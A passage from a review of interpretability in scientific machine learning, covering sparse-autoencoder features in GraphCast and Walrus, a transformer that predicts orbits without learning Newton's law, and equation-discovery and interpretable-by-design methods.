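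Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, used the same autoencoder on seven cyclones that intensified rapidly. They chose one feature associated with rising air and another associated with rotation near the surface. When they reduced each feature to the level typical of days without storms, the predicted central pressure fell less. The median difference was 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for the first feature and 3.0 hPa for the second, compared with less than 0.1 hPa for control features. The controls were a fairly weak comparison because Gu and Last matched them by how often they are active worldwide. Inside the storms, they were only about 2% as active as the rising-air feature, so there was little to remove.

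GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast such storms intensify, and Gu and Last also tried to correct this by amplifying the two features. When they chose the best amplification strength for each storm in hindsight, the error in central pressure fell by a median of 51% for the rising-air feature and 42% for the rotation feature. A forecaster doesn't know the best strength in advance, so a fairer test is to choose it using the other six storms.

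| Forecast | Median error in central pressure (hPa) |
|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 |
| Rising-air feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Rotation feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other six storms added | 2.3 |

Amplifying the rising-air feature made the forecasts worse. The rotation feature helped, but a simple correction that needs no access to the model's activations did slightly better. Steering has the advantage of changing the whole storm consistently, whereas the correction changes only the reported pressure. Neither result shows that the forecasts got closer to the real storms, because Gu and Last measured the errors against ERA5. Its grid is too coarse to resolve the centre of a cyclone, and its lowest pressures for these storms are more than 40 hPa too high.

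### Features locked to the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features show the mesh pattern when plotted on a map, often regardless of the weather. This is probably because the nodes differ in the number and length of their connections. Each of the 12 corners of the original icosahedron has 35 incoming edges, while three quarters of the nodes have only six, all short. Language models can have features for a token's position, but their attention doesn't give a fixed set of tokens extra connections in this way.

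For someone who wants to learn about the atmosphere, these features are artefacts. Weather transformers can leave similar traces. Beylich and colleagues looked at the changes that layers make to the forecast, and saw a fine checkerboard in Aurora and larger tiles in ArchesWeather.

Gu and Last developed a test for such features. They shifted the weather east or west by a fixed angle and measured whether a feature's activity moved with the weather or stayed at the same nodes:

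s = correlation with staying − correlation with moving.

Six of the 4,096 features had an s of at least 0.5 at all five angles tested. Removing one of these raised the 48-hour forecast error for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 1.5 metres, or 19%. Removing a feature that covers a similar area but isn't locked to the mesh had almost no effect.

So a feature can mean nothing to a meteorologist and still matter to the forecast, and a developer who removed all such features to clean up the model could make it worse. Several of the other mesh-locked features mattered much less, and it is unclear what the important one does. Gu and Last suggest that mesh-locked features may help carry local information across the globe, but a first test of this on another of the six found almost no effect. Later layers may instead depend on a roughly constant value at those nodes, so that setting it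 to zero would disrupt them even if it carried no information about the weather. Replacing the feature with its average instead of zero would distinguish these explanations.

### Autoencoders on other weather models

The standard autoencoder applies the same threshold rule to every feature, which may not suit weather. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) argues that phenomena such as blocking set in abruptly and then level off. Cheon therefore let each feature learn its own response curve and tested the design on SONNY, a small weather transformer.

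With the new design, 95.2% of 1,024 features were in use, compared with 55.5% for a standard autoencoder. These figures aren't quite comparable, because Cheon used a different criterion to decide whether the new features were in use, based on the size of their curves. The standard autoencoder also reconstructed the activations slightly better, accounting for 86.6% of the variance, compared with 84.2% for the new design.

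On the maps for 27 June 2019, one of the new features peaked over western Europe during a record heatwave, with its centre about 2 degrees from the heatwave's. The closest feature in the standard autoencoder was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both designs had a feature within 3 degrees. Individual response curves may therefore help with heatwaves more than with cyclones. The difference in design might also explain why MacMillan and Ouellette found no good feature for blocking, since the heatwave feature overlapped with a blocking high. But matching one well-known event is much easier than achieving a high F1 over three years.

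Steering with the heatwave feature warmed the forecast for Europe by up to 1.42 °C on average, and by more than 3 °C in parts of France, Spain and Portugal. The warming was almost exactly proportional to the strength of the steering. Cheon takes this as a sign that the feature measures the intensity of a heatwave, but the evidence is weak because small changes to the input of almost any smooth function have proportional effects on its output. Cheon studied one layer of one model and only these two kinds of weather.

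Other researchers have begun to use autoencoders elsewhere in the Earth sciences. *SAE-Xplainers* (2026) uses rules to help interpret features for extreme Earth events, and *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies autoencoders to numerical summaries of places on Earth.

### Explanation methods in climate science

Climate scientists had ways of explaining neural networks before autoencoders arrived. Most of these relate a model's output directly to its input, and Beylich and colleagues list three kinds. Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how much the forecast changes. Gradient methods calculate the slope of the output with respect to every input value at once. Game-theoretic methods add an input to many combinations of the others and average the change it makes. Applied to a forecast of Hurricane Ida, each would map the places and variables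 that the predicted strength depended on.

Unlike autoencoders, these methods need no dictionary, so they have no features that change between training runs and no feature names to get wrong. They also measure an effect on the output itself, as in-silico mutagenesis does for DNA models. A forecaster who wants to know why today's prediction for a storm differs from yesterday's would do better to start with these methods than with an autoencoder.

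Maps of sensitive inputs don't show what happens between input and output. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) gives this as its reason for looking inside a model of air pollution. Pollution depends on how chemicals, emissions and winds act together, and an input map can't show whether the model represents those processes. Similarly, an input map could show that GraphCast's forecast of polar temperature depends on the season and nearby air temperature, but not whether GraphCast first combines them into an estimate of sea ice.

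## Walrus: features that do not match standard fluid physics

GraphCast models only the atmosphere, and meteorologists already had names for most of what its features showed. Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer from the research group Polymathic AI, was trained on nineteen physical scenarios from astrophysics, geoscience, plasma physics, acoustics and ordinary fluid flow. It may have learned principles that these systems share, or it may have memorised regularities of each one. In *Sparse Probes and Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) looked for shared principles by training a sparse autoencoder on Walrus and examining one of the simplest flows in its training data. Some features had clear patterns, but none consistently matched a quantity that fluid physicists use.

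### The test flow

Walrus takes several recent states of a system and predicts the next one. It divides a two-dimensional flow into 32 × 32 patches, whatever the resolution of the data, and treats each patch as a token. Each of its 40 blocks applies attention across time steps and then across locations. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald gave it six states from a simulation and had it predict a single step, so errors couldn't build up.

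The simulations come from Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *The Well*, a 15-terabyte collection that supplied most of Walrus's training data. It includes 1,120 simulations of shear flow, in which neighbouring layers of fluid start out moving in opposite directions. Small disturbances at the boundaries grow and can roll up into vortices. The velocity u follows

∂u/∂t + u·∇u = −∇p + νΔu, with ∇·u = 0,

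where p is pressure and ν is viscosity. The simulations differ in their starting layout and in two numbers. The Reynolds number is 1/ν here, so vortices last longer when it is high. The Schmidt number determines how quickly a dye in the fluid spreads out. The flow carries the dye along, but the dye has no effect on the flow.

To compare features with known physics, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald used enstrophy, a measure of how much a flow swirls. A tiny paddle wheel placed in the fluid would spin at a rate proportional to the vorticity,

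ω = ∂u_y/∂x − ∂u_x/∂y,

which is positive for one direction of spin and negative for the other. Enstrophy is the sum of its square over the whole area:

E = ∫ ω² dx dy.

A round patch of area A that turns like a wheel at rate Ω has a vorticity of 2Ω and contributes 4Ω²A, so doubling Ω quadruples the contribution. A uniform stream contributes nothing, but the boundary between two opposing streams contributes even before any vortex forms, because a paddle wheel placed there would spin.

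### Choosing among 22,528 features

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald trained a TopK autoencoder on block 20, in the middle of the network, using 112 simulations. It expands the 2,816 numbers for each token into 22,528 features, of which 32 can be active at once. They then had to choose which features to study, but nobody has labelled the parts of these simulated flows. InterPLM, by contrast, could match its features to a protein database, and GraphCast's features could be compared with outlines of past cyclones.

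They chose one simulation, number 50, as a reference. At each time step they added up a feature's activity over all 1,024 tokens, and they compared the result with the enstrophy at that step using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dₜ² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of steps and dₜ is the difference between step t's rank by activity and its rank by enstrophy. The best feature, number 11253, had a ρ of 0.85. To see what chance would produce, they shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and recalculated the correlations. The 99th percentile was 0.30.

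Feature 11253 is far above that threshold, but so are many others. According to the paper's main text, about 10% of the features exceed it, which is

0.10 × 22,528 ≈ 2,250 features.

A figure caption in the same paper gives 6%, or about 1,350. If shuffling represented chance correctly and no feature were related to enstrophy, about 1%, or 225, would pass. A physicist spending five minutes per feature would need almost 190 hours to inspect 2,250 of them, and the ranking doesn't show which ones Walrus uses to compute the flow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald conclude that correlation with a single physical quantity isn't enough to find the features that matter.

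There is a further problem, which comes from the flow itself. Nothing stirs the fluid after the start, and the equation above then implies

dE/dt = −2ν ∫ |∇ω|² dx dy ≤ 0.

Enstrophy can only fall as the simulation runs, so ranking the time steps by enstrophy puts them in order of time, and any feature that fell at every step would score 1. A feature could therefore score 0.85 because it tracks swirling, or because it tracks something else that fades over time, such as the contrast in the dye.

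The shuffling test can't tell these apart, because shuffling destroys the steady decline. Statisticians have known for a century that two unrelated series often appear linked when each changes gradually. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, Harris (2020) simulated pairs of independent series that usually stay in the same state from one step to the next, and a standard test wrongly found a link in most of them. He proposes shifting one series in time instead of shuffling it, but this requires a series whose statistics don't change over time, which rules out enstrophy.

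Rosenfeld and Sonnewald also repeated the ranking, apparently with the rate of change of enstrophy, and the best feature scored only 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48. A low score is expected if much of the 0.85 came from a shared trend. The best score in a ranking across all the simulations was 0.88. If that ranking pooled their time steps, differences between flows also contributed to the score, making it less likely that the feature only tracks time. A cleaner test would take a single time step, such as step 40, and check whether a feature is more active in the simulations that have more enstrophy then. Time can't produce a correlation there because it is the same for all of them.

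### Features that keep or lose their role

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald next mapped the top features at steps 15, 40, 60 and 80 in three simulations.

| Simulation | Reynolds number | Schmidt number | Top features chosen on that simulation | Top features chosen on all simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.1 | No coherent patterns | Little activity |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.2 | Large patches that coincide with visible structures | Clear patterns at step 15, which don't persist |
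| 56 | 50,000 | 0.1 | Less coherent patterns | Much the same as in simulation 50 at step 15, then different |

In simulation 50, feature 11253 stays active along the right side of a channel between two boundaries. It is also active in a diagonal stripe that moves and then fades. Feature 1453 is active across a large area in the centre. It has a similar pattern in simulation 56 at step 15, but disappears by step 40.

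The strongest agreement was between simulations 50 and 56 at step 15, where all ten features chosen across simulations looked alike in both. Feature 7090 was active in the layers with one colour of dye and feature 8245 in the layers with the other. Another feature marked areas surrounded by high enstrophy. At later steps the agreement broke down, and features that had marked one vortex didn't reliably mark others of a similar shape.

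A feature that disappears may still be working correctly. At step 15 the layers are still nearly straight, and a feature that represents a straight layer should switch off once the layer breaks up. The names "feature for the yellow layer" and "feature for the blue layer" also suggest that some of these features follow the dye or the direction of the stream. If so, enstrophy was the wrong quantity to compare them with. Correlating each map point by point with the dye, velocity, pressure and vorticity would be an easy way to check.

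A single feature is also hard to judge from four snapshots because fluids move. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization*, Hu, Glatt and Liu (2026) studied a graph network that predicts the regular train of vortices behind a cylinder. They looked for pairs of autoencoder features that rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart, like a sine and a cosine. Each feature fades during part of the cycle, but the pair follows the vortices throughout. Rotating these pairs together to correct a prediction's timing reduced the error by 26.1%, compared with 16.0% for the same procedure on principal components (the directions of greatest variation) and 4.1% on the raw activations. Strengthening single features or holding them at a fixed value had no effect or ruined the prediction. A shear flow has no regular cycle, so the method wouldn't apply directly, but a Walrus feature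 that seems to lose its role could still be half of a pair.

### Errors at small scales

Walrus's one-step predictions look right to the eye but have a systematic error in their energy spectrum, which shows how much energy of motion is in waves of each length. In simulation 50, the predictions had too little energy at wavenumbers of about 8 to 15 and too much above 15, where the waves are shortest. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald infer that Walrus adds too much small-scale structure. Elsewhere they suggest that it smooths the flow too much, and note that neither pattern holds for every combination of parameters.

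The wavenumber at which the excess begins may help identify its cause. With 32 tokens along each side, at most 16 waves fit across the flow if each crest and trough gets its own token. Walrus has to encode anything finer within a single token's activation. The excess may therefore come from how the model divides up space rather than from a failure to learn fluid physics. If the excess begins near the same wavenumber in unrelated kinds of flow, the division into tokens is the more likely cause.

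Rosenfeld and Sonnewald write in their abstract that they connect parts of these errors to changes in particular features. In their analysis, they are more cautious and conclude that the relationship between errors and internal representations is unclear. Blurred predictions may leave less structure for features to represent, or Walrus may spread information over many weakly active features. The researchers can't distinguish between these possibilities.

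### A bad tool or an unfamiliar representation

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald examined one layer with one autoencoder on one kind of flow, and they say that any of their choices, including the ranking, could have produced spurious patterns or hidden real ones. They also warn that searching through more than 20,000 features risks confirmation bias. So the mismatch with standard physics could mean that the autoencoder is a poor tool for this model, that Walrus relies on shortcuts, or that Walrus represents fluids in a valid way that physicists don't use.

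Simulations with known answers would help most, and *The Well* already contains some. Its 1,120 shear flows cover every combination of 4 Reynolds numbers, 7 Schmidt numbers and 40 starting layouts. Because the dye doesn't affect the flow, the seven simulations that share a Reynolds number and a layout should have the same velocity, pressure and enstrophy at every step. A feature that represents swirling should behave identically in all seven, and any feature that differs among them must depend on the dye.

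The flow also repeats at its edges, so shifting all of it sideways by a few tokens gives another exact solution. A feature that represents something physical should shift by the same amount. Gu and Last's similar test on GraphCast was less clean, because shifting the weather puts it over different land and sea.

Comparing features with known solutions can mislead if the comparison is too easy to pass. In *PhysSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) trained autoencoders on small networks meant to solve six equations, then compared the features with independently obtained solutions. The highest correlation, 0.951, came from a network whose solution was 95% wrong. Its equation describes a wave moving at speed 30, and the feature matched x − 30t, where x is position and t is time. This quantity stays constant for a point moving with the wave. Patil and colleagues take the match as a sign that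 the network had learned the equation's basic structure despite failing to solve it. But 30t varies far more than x. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, time alone has a correlation of −0.998 with x − 30t, so the feature may track little more than time.

The same study found that autoencoders can hide a familiar quantity by splitting it between features. Feature strengths can't be negative, so a quantity with two signs, such as vorticity, needs at least two features. Adding the best feature of the opposite sign raised the average share of variation explained from 42% to 51%. On Walrus, separate features for clockwise and anticlockwise vortices might each match enstrophy badly, though together they would represent vorticity well.

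A linear probe for vorticity would show this. If the probe succeeds at block 20 while single features fail, the problem is in the autoencoder. Running the probe at several layers would also show whether block 20 was a poor choice, since GraphCast's features for cyclone positions changed noticeably from layer to layer. The probe would need to be compared with one on an untrained model, because vorticity is just a difference between neighbouring velocities, which Walrus receives as input.

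Retraining the autoencoder would show which features are accidents of a particular run. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large autoencoder for a language model recurred when they changed the random starting values. They also found that the TopK design was less consistent than an older one. Patil and colleagues found close matches between runs for only 1% to 2% of features. Nobody has reported a second autoencoder run for Walrus, so we don't know whether feature 11253 would reappear.

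*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to use such runs. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that many features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group almost never did. A Walrus study could keep the recurring features and analyse the rest as a group, since unstable features tend to share a subspace.

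Repeated runs can all miss the same thing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that autoencoders recovered almost only the most common features in artificial data where some features were much more common than others. If straight layers fill more of the training data than vortices do, the Walrus dictionary may describe the layers well and the vortices badly. That would explain why its features look clearest at step 15. Training another autoencoder with extra examples of vortices would test this.

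None of these tests shows that Walrus uses a feature. Showing that requires an intervention like the one that strengthened a hurricane in GraphCast, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald didn't attempt one. They mention that Fear and colleagues (2025) have studied Walrus with steering vectors, in a paper whose title claims causal control of concepts across domains. Steering with a direction chosen for a known concept can confirm that the model uses that concept, but it doesn't explain the features that match no known concept. To test those, a researcher could remove a recurring feature and measure how the predicted flow changes. If the same kind of change appears in flows that weren't used to choose the feature, and removing equally active features doesn't cause it, physicists would have good reason to look for a formula that describes it.

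## An orbit predictor without Newton's law, and the case for interpretable design

With Walrus, it was unclear whether the mismatch with known physics came from the model or the autoencoder. A planet circling a star is an easier case, because one short law determines its motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict such orbits and then tested whether it had learned the law. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict forces, the forces it predicted didn't follow Newton's law. Posner and colleagues treat this as the starkest evidence for their view that explanatory structure has to come from training.

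### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token, so their 109-million-parameter model predicted a planet's next position much as a language model predicts the next word. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

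Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model can predict orbits without it. Kepler described them as ellipses decades before Newton explained why they have that shape.

Vafa and colleagues tested what the transformer had learned by training it a little further on new tasks and looking at how it generalised from a few examples. They call this an "inductive bias probe", but unlike the probes discussed so far, it doesn't examine the model's activations. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should give similar answers for two systems with similar masses, relative positions and velocities. The researchers trained 100 copies, each on 100 examples of a different simple function of these quantities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different systems,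 and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems with a single planet. They then ran symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for other systems. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, among them

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

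For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts the force from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from those predictions in all five samples.

The search returns its best formula even when the predictions are poor, and the formula then depends on the errors in the sample, so the strange formulas are not laws that the transformer follows. The comparison method also had the advantage of receiving the masses. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the positions reveal almost nothing about that mass, which is one factor in the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two forces from every test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of comparable mass, whose motion around their common centre reveals both masses. The search then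 found F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

Experiments on the board game Othello suggest why a good predictor might not have learned the underlying state. When a network trained to predict moves was then trained to reproduce the board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right set of legal moves. Its original training had rewarded it only for learning distinctions that affect the next move.

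The Othello results also give a reason to doubt the inductive bias probe. By its measures, a transformer pretrained on game records did no better than an untrained one. It scored 0.70 against 0.71 for treating identical boards alike, and 0.62 against 0.84 for telling different boards apart. Yet when the researchers then trained both to predict which player had more pieces, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Pretraining had evidently given the transformer useful information about the board that the probe did not detect.

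### Fitting ellipses or computing forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure, starting with the bins. The transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. A linear probe on Vafa and colleagues' published model recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. Such a poor map of space makes 1/r² hard to compute.

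In smaller experiments on sine waves, the quality of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on unbinned coordinates. At first, errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training prevented this, and with the right amount of noise these models beat the binned ones at every amount of data tested. The models still didn't represent forces precisely until the researchers limited how many past positions they could use.

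| Past positions available | Force, R² of linear probe | Shape of the ellipse, R² of linear probe | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | More accurate |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Less accurate |

With 100 positions, the model seems to fit an ellipse and continue along it. With two, it has to work from the planet's current motion, which is how Newton's law works. For a short time step Δt, the law implies

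xₜ₊₁ ≈ 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aΔt²,

where x is the position and a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force.

This equation makes the result for two positions less surprising. Subtraction gives the acceleration from the two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, so a linear probe may find the force's components in any accurate model of this kind. The strength of the force is better evidence, because it isn't a weighted sum of positions. Steering the supposed force and checking whether the predicted path bends accordingly would show whether the model uses it. All the orbits had the same star mass, so the model could at most have learned one star's pull, not how the pull depends on mass.

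In a blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (2026), Liu argues that Vafa and colleagues' transformer learned Kepler's laws instead of Newton's. The evidence is indirect, because Liu and colleagues found ellipses by probing their own models, not Vafa's. He also argues, convincingly, that when predicting single orbits is the only task, several different internal models can do it equally well. A model that relies on ellipses would fail on chaotic motion, so he suggests training on more varied systems, or having some attention heads use only recent positions while others see the whole history.

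### Posner, Lei and Schölkopf's argument

The case for building structure in during training has three steps:

1. Interpretability reveals how a model works, not how the world works.
2. Models can predict accurately without containing the mechanism behind their data, and existing models often do.
3. Researchers can't extract a mechanism that isn't there, so they have to encourage explanatory structure during training.

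Interpretability studies the model, whether or not the model was designed to be readable. If a readable model contains a module that looks like a force, physicists still have to check whether the force exists. Features of ordinary models can also lead to hypotheses about nature, as they did in the nanobody study.

The orbit experiment is evidence that a model can predict well without learning the mechanism, but not that this happens often. The single-cell models that Posner and colleagues also cite predict no better than simple averages, so they are not another example. Vafa and colleagues tested the orbit model's behaviour and did not search for a mechanism with interpretability tools, so their result is not a failure of those tools. When Liu and colleagues looked inside similar models, they found ellipses in some and forces in others.

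One small model trained on one narrow task also doesn't settle what large models learn. Vafa and colleagues gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and 10 of 450 force values, then asked for the rest without saying that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Newton's law appears many times in the physics texts these models were trained on, so the result doesn't show that they lacked the law, only that they failed to apply it here. *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026) found that the video generators it tested had learned physical laws to varying degrees, and concludes that a physically wrong video doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the law.

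Even when a model really lacks a mechanism, researchers may not have to design it in themselves, since more varied data might also produce it. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that larger predictive models may eventually develop some of these properties through scale alone, and argue only that design is the more direct route.

Liu and colleagues' experiment is the best support for that view, because a simple restriction made the force much easier to read. But the restricted model made worse long forecasts, and the researchers limited it to two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two. Nobody knows the corresponding restriction for gene regulation. Built-in structure should therefore help most where scientists know the general form of a law but not its details.

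### Distilling a network into a formula

Genetic programming, a version of symbolic regression, starts with many random formulas, changes and recombines the best ones, and repeats this for many generations. It records the most accurate formula of each length, and the researcher looks for the point beyond which extra length adds little accuracy.

The same search can turn part of a neural network into an equation. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered Newton's law of gravity from a graph network trained on orbits. Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so it had to learn only the force between two bodies. A researcher can isolate the part that computes this force, feed it chosen masses and distances, and record the forces it returns.

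Suppose the network returns these values, in units where G = 1:

| m₁ | m₂ | r | Force from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1.49 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.68 |

The search might then produce the following candidates. A candidate's length is its total number of variables, constants and operations. The available operations are addition, multiplication, 1/x and cosine.

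| Formula | Length | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| m₁m₂ | 3 | 2.12 |
| m₁m₂/r | 6 | 0.62 |
| m₁m₂/r² | 8 | 0.013 |
| m₁m₂/r² − 0.01 cos(πm₁) | 15 | 0.003 |

Going from r to r² adds two symbols and makes the error almost 50 times smaller. The cosine adds seven symbols and fits the network's small mistakes, which reduces the error by a factor of less than five. A sensible rule therefore picks the third formula. If the network's forces were badly wrong, there would be no clear stopping point, and cosines like those in Vafa and colleagues' formulas would be as good as anything else.

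Another method, SINDy, starts from a list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and xy, and finds the few that best explain how a system changes. The list grows quickly with the number of variables. Three variables give 20 terms up to the third power, but the 227 values that GraphCast predicts at a single point give about two million, not counting neighbouring points. SINDy also needs the right variables. An autoencoder can sometimes supply them, for instance by compressing a video of a pendulum into its angle and speed of rotation.

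Posner and colleagues write that equation discovery has mostly rediscovered known laws of isolated systems. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, are more positive and list new models of turbulence, plasmas and flows in the Earth sciences. Both can be right if, in the new cases, scientists already knew the variables and most of the equation. In turbulence, for example, equation discovery typically supplies a missing term for the effect of eddies too small to simulate.

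### Networks with readable parts

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are meant to make the network itself readable as a formula. Instead of weights and one fixed nonlinear function, they learn a separate curve for each connection and add up the results. With two layers, such a network computes

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_qp(x_p)),

where every Φ and φ is a curve with one input. Newton's law needs only four curves, because

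m₁m₂/r² = exp(log m₁ + log m₂ − 2 log r).

A researcher could plot the network's curves, recognise three logarithms and an exponential, and write down the law. Such networks can in principle represent any continuous function over a limited range, but the theorem that shows this uses 2n + 1 sums for n inputs. GraphCast's 227 values would need more than 100,000 curves, and nothing guarantees that they would be simple enough to recognise. Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced these networks in 2024 and used them to rediscover known relations between properties of mathematical knots, but training was about ten times slower than for an ordinary network of the same size.

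Other designs guarantee a physical property. A Hamiltonian neural network learns the energy H of a system from its positions q and momenta p, and derives the motion from the slopes of H:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The energy then stays constant, because

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

This is true even if the network has learned the wrong energy, so conservation alone doesn't show that it has found the mechanism. A weaker approach only encourages the model to conserve energy, and *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) found that this doesn't guarantee conservation. To use the strict version on viscous fluids like those in Walrus's training data, the designer would have to add a term for the energy of motion they lose.

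Posner and colleagues want models to discover the parts as well. They propose Mechanistic World Models, which would contain a library of reusable mechanisms and a record of which variables each one acts on. The same gravity mechanism could connect the Sun to the Earth in one system and Jupiter to its moons in another. Training would minimise

Ω_p + Ω_c + Σₑ Lₑ,

where Ω_p measures the complexity of the variables and mechanisms, Ω_c penalises a failure to reuse them, and Lₑ is the prediction error in system e.

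Nobody has built a complete model of this kind. Posner and colleagues consider COMET the closest. Its modules compete to explain how objects move, and in a new environment it selects a suitable module for each object. It handles only pairwise interactions and doesn't yet scale. Of the ten existing methods they compare, they say only SPARTAN has an architecture that could scale. SPARTAN uses attention with a penalty on the number of connections, and learns which variables interact but not the variables or mechanisms themselves.

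They are hopeful because the same kind of attention has produced simpler circuits in models with up to 7 billion parameters. But by their own argument, a simpler circuit is a property of the model and may be unrelated to the mechanism in the world.

### Whether a short formula is an explanation

Vinuesa and colleagues hold that scientific explanations should be as simple as the data allow. They accept complicated models if people can understand them step by step, but see a short equation as an especially clear explanation. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the definition and importance of interpretability in scientific machine learning*, think that treating short equations as explanations confuses brevity with an understanding of the physical mechanism. They classified 16 works on finding equations according to what each seemed to mean by "interpretable". All 16 meant a short formula, and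 eight also meant that a reader can see how the formula behaves over a wide range. Only two meant that scientists understand the physical mechanism.

In one of their examples, an engineer pushes on the end of a beam with force F, and symbolic regression finds that the end moves by

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. The engineer recognises ordinary elasticity in the first term and a stiffening effect in the second. Now let F be hours of study and u a test score. The formula is just as short, but it no longer points to any known mechanism. The engineer's understanding came from knowing about beams.

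A long formula can also have a clear meaning. Rowan and Doostan cite an equation that a neural network fitted for the energy stored in a stretched material. It is full of nested logarithms and exponentials, and few people could predict its behaviour by looking at it, but an engineer knows what it represents and where it belongs in the theory of materials.

They therefore call a learned model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in a measured part of a model derived that way. Short formulas are still useful because someone is more likely to derive them later.

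This definition suits researchers who want to learn about nature, but it is less helpful for checking a model. It would count a huge neural network for stored energy as interpretable even if no engineer could tell how the material behaves when stretched further than in the training data. Anyone relying on the prediction needs to know how the material behaves there, whether or not the formula has a derivation.

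The definition also excludes new basic principles, the most ambitious kind of discovery, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from. Rowan and Doostan accept this limit. Even a less basic law may not become interpretable until long after its discovery. Kepler's laws were short and accurate, but by this standard they became interpretable only about 70 years later, when Newton derived them. A correct formula found inside a scientific model could remain unexplained for just as long.

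## Image and diagnostic models: claims of new knowledge

Researchers who interpret image classifiers and diagnostic models usually hope to find something smaller than a short law like Kepler's, such as a visible difference between two kinds of cell or a measurement that separates patients from healthy people. In an example from IFP, experts studied a classifier of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and extracted visual characteristics that earlier researchers had missed. Whether such a finding counts as new knowledge depends on the evidence for it outside the model.

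### Four levels of evidence

Shi and colleagues' six levels grade what researchers know about a feature inside a network. A claim about nature needs its own scale.

| Level | What researchers have shown | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | A feature matches a concept that scientists already knew | The method may find only familiar concepts |
| Noticed | The model points to a pattern that nobody had described | Chance, or a quirk of the model or the data |
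| Confirmed on independent data | The pattern recurs in samples that played no part in finding it | Both sets of samples may share a hidden cause |
| Confirmed by experiment | Changing the supposed cause changes the pattern as predicted | The result may not hold under other conditions |

Most findings from protein, DNA and weather models are recoveries of existing knowledge. The uncharacterised nanobody residues found with ESM-2 are an exception and count as "noticed".

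### Rediscovering known concepts

Researchers can't check a search for unknown concepts against known answers, so they first test their methods on concepts they already know. Donhauser, Ulicna and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning*, using models trained on microscope images of cells. They chose these images partly because people can't easily interpret them and don't know in advance which concepts a model should contain.

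Their method is in the same family as sparse autoencoders but differs from the standard ones in how it selects features and prepares the activations. It selects features with an algorithm called Iterative Codebook Feature Learning. Iterative methods typically choose a feature, subtract its contribution, and choose the next one from what remains. This can avoid the mistake in the earlier example, where the activation was (4, 3, 1, 6) and a TopK autoencoder with K = 3 picked feature 6 because it overlapped with feature 4. Subtracting feature 4 first leaves (4, 3, 1, 0), and then subtracting feature 5 leaves (0, 0, 1, 0). Feature 3 now scores 1 and feature 6 only 0.8, so the method picks feature 3 and the reconstruction is perfect.

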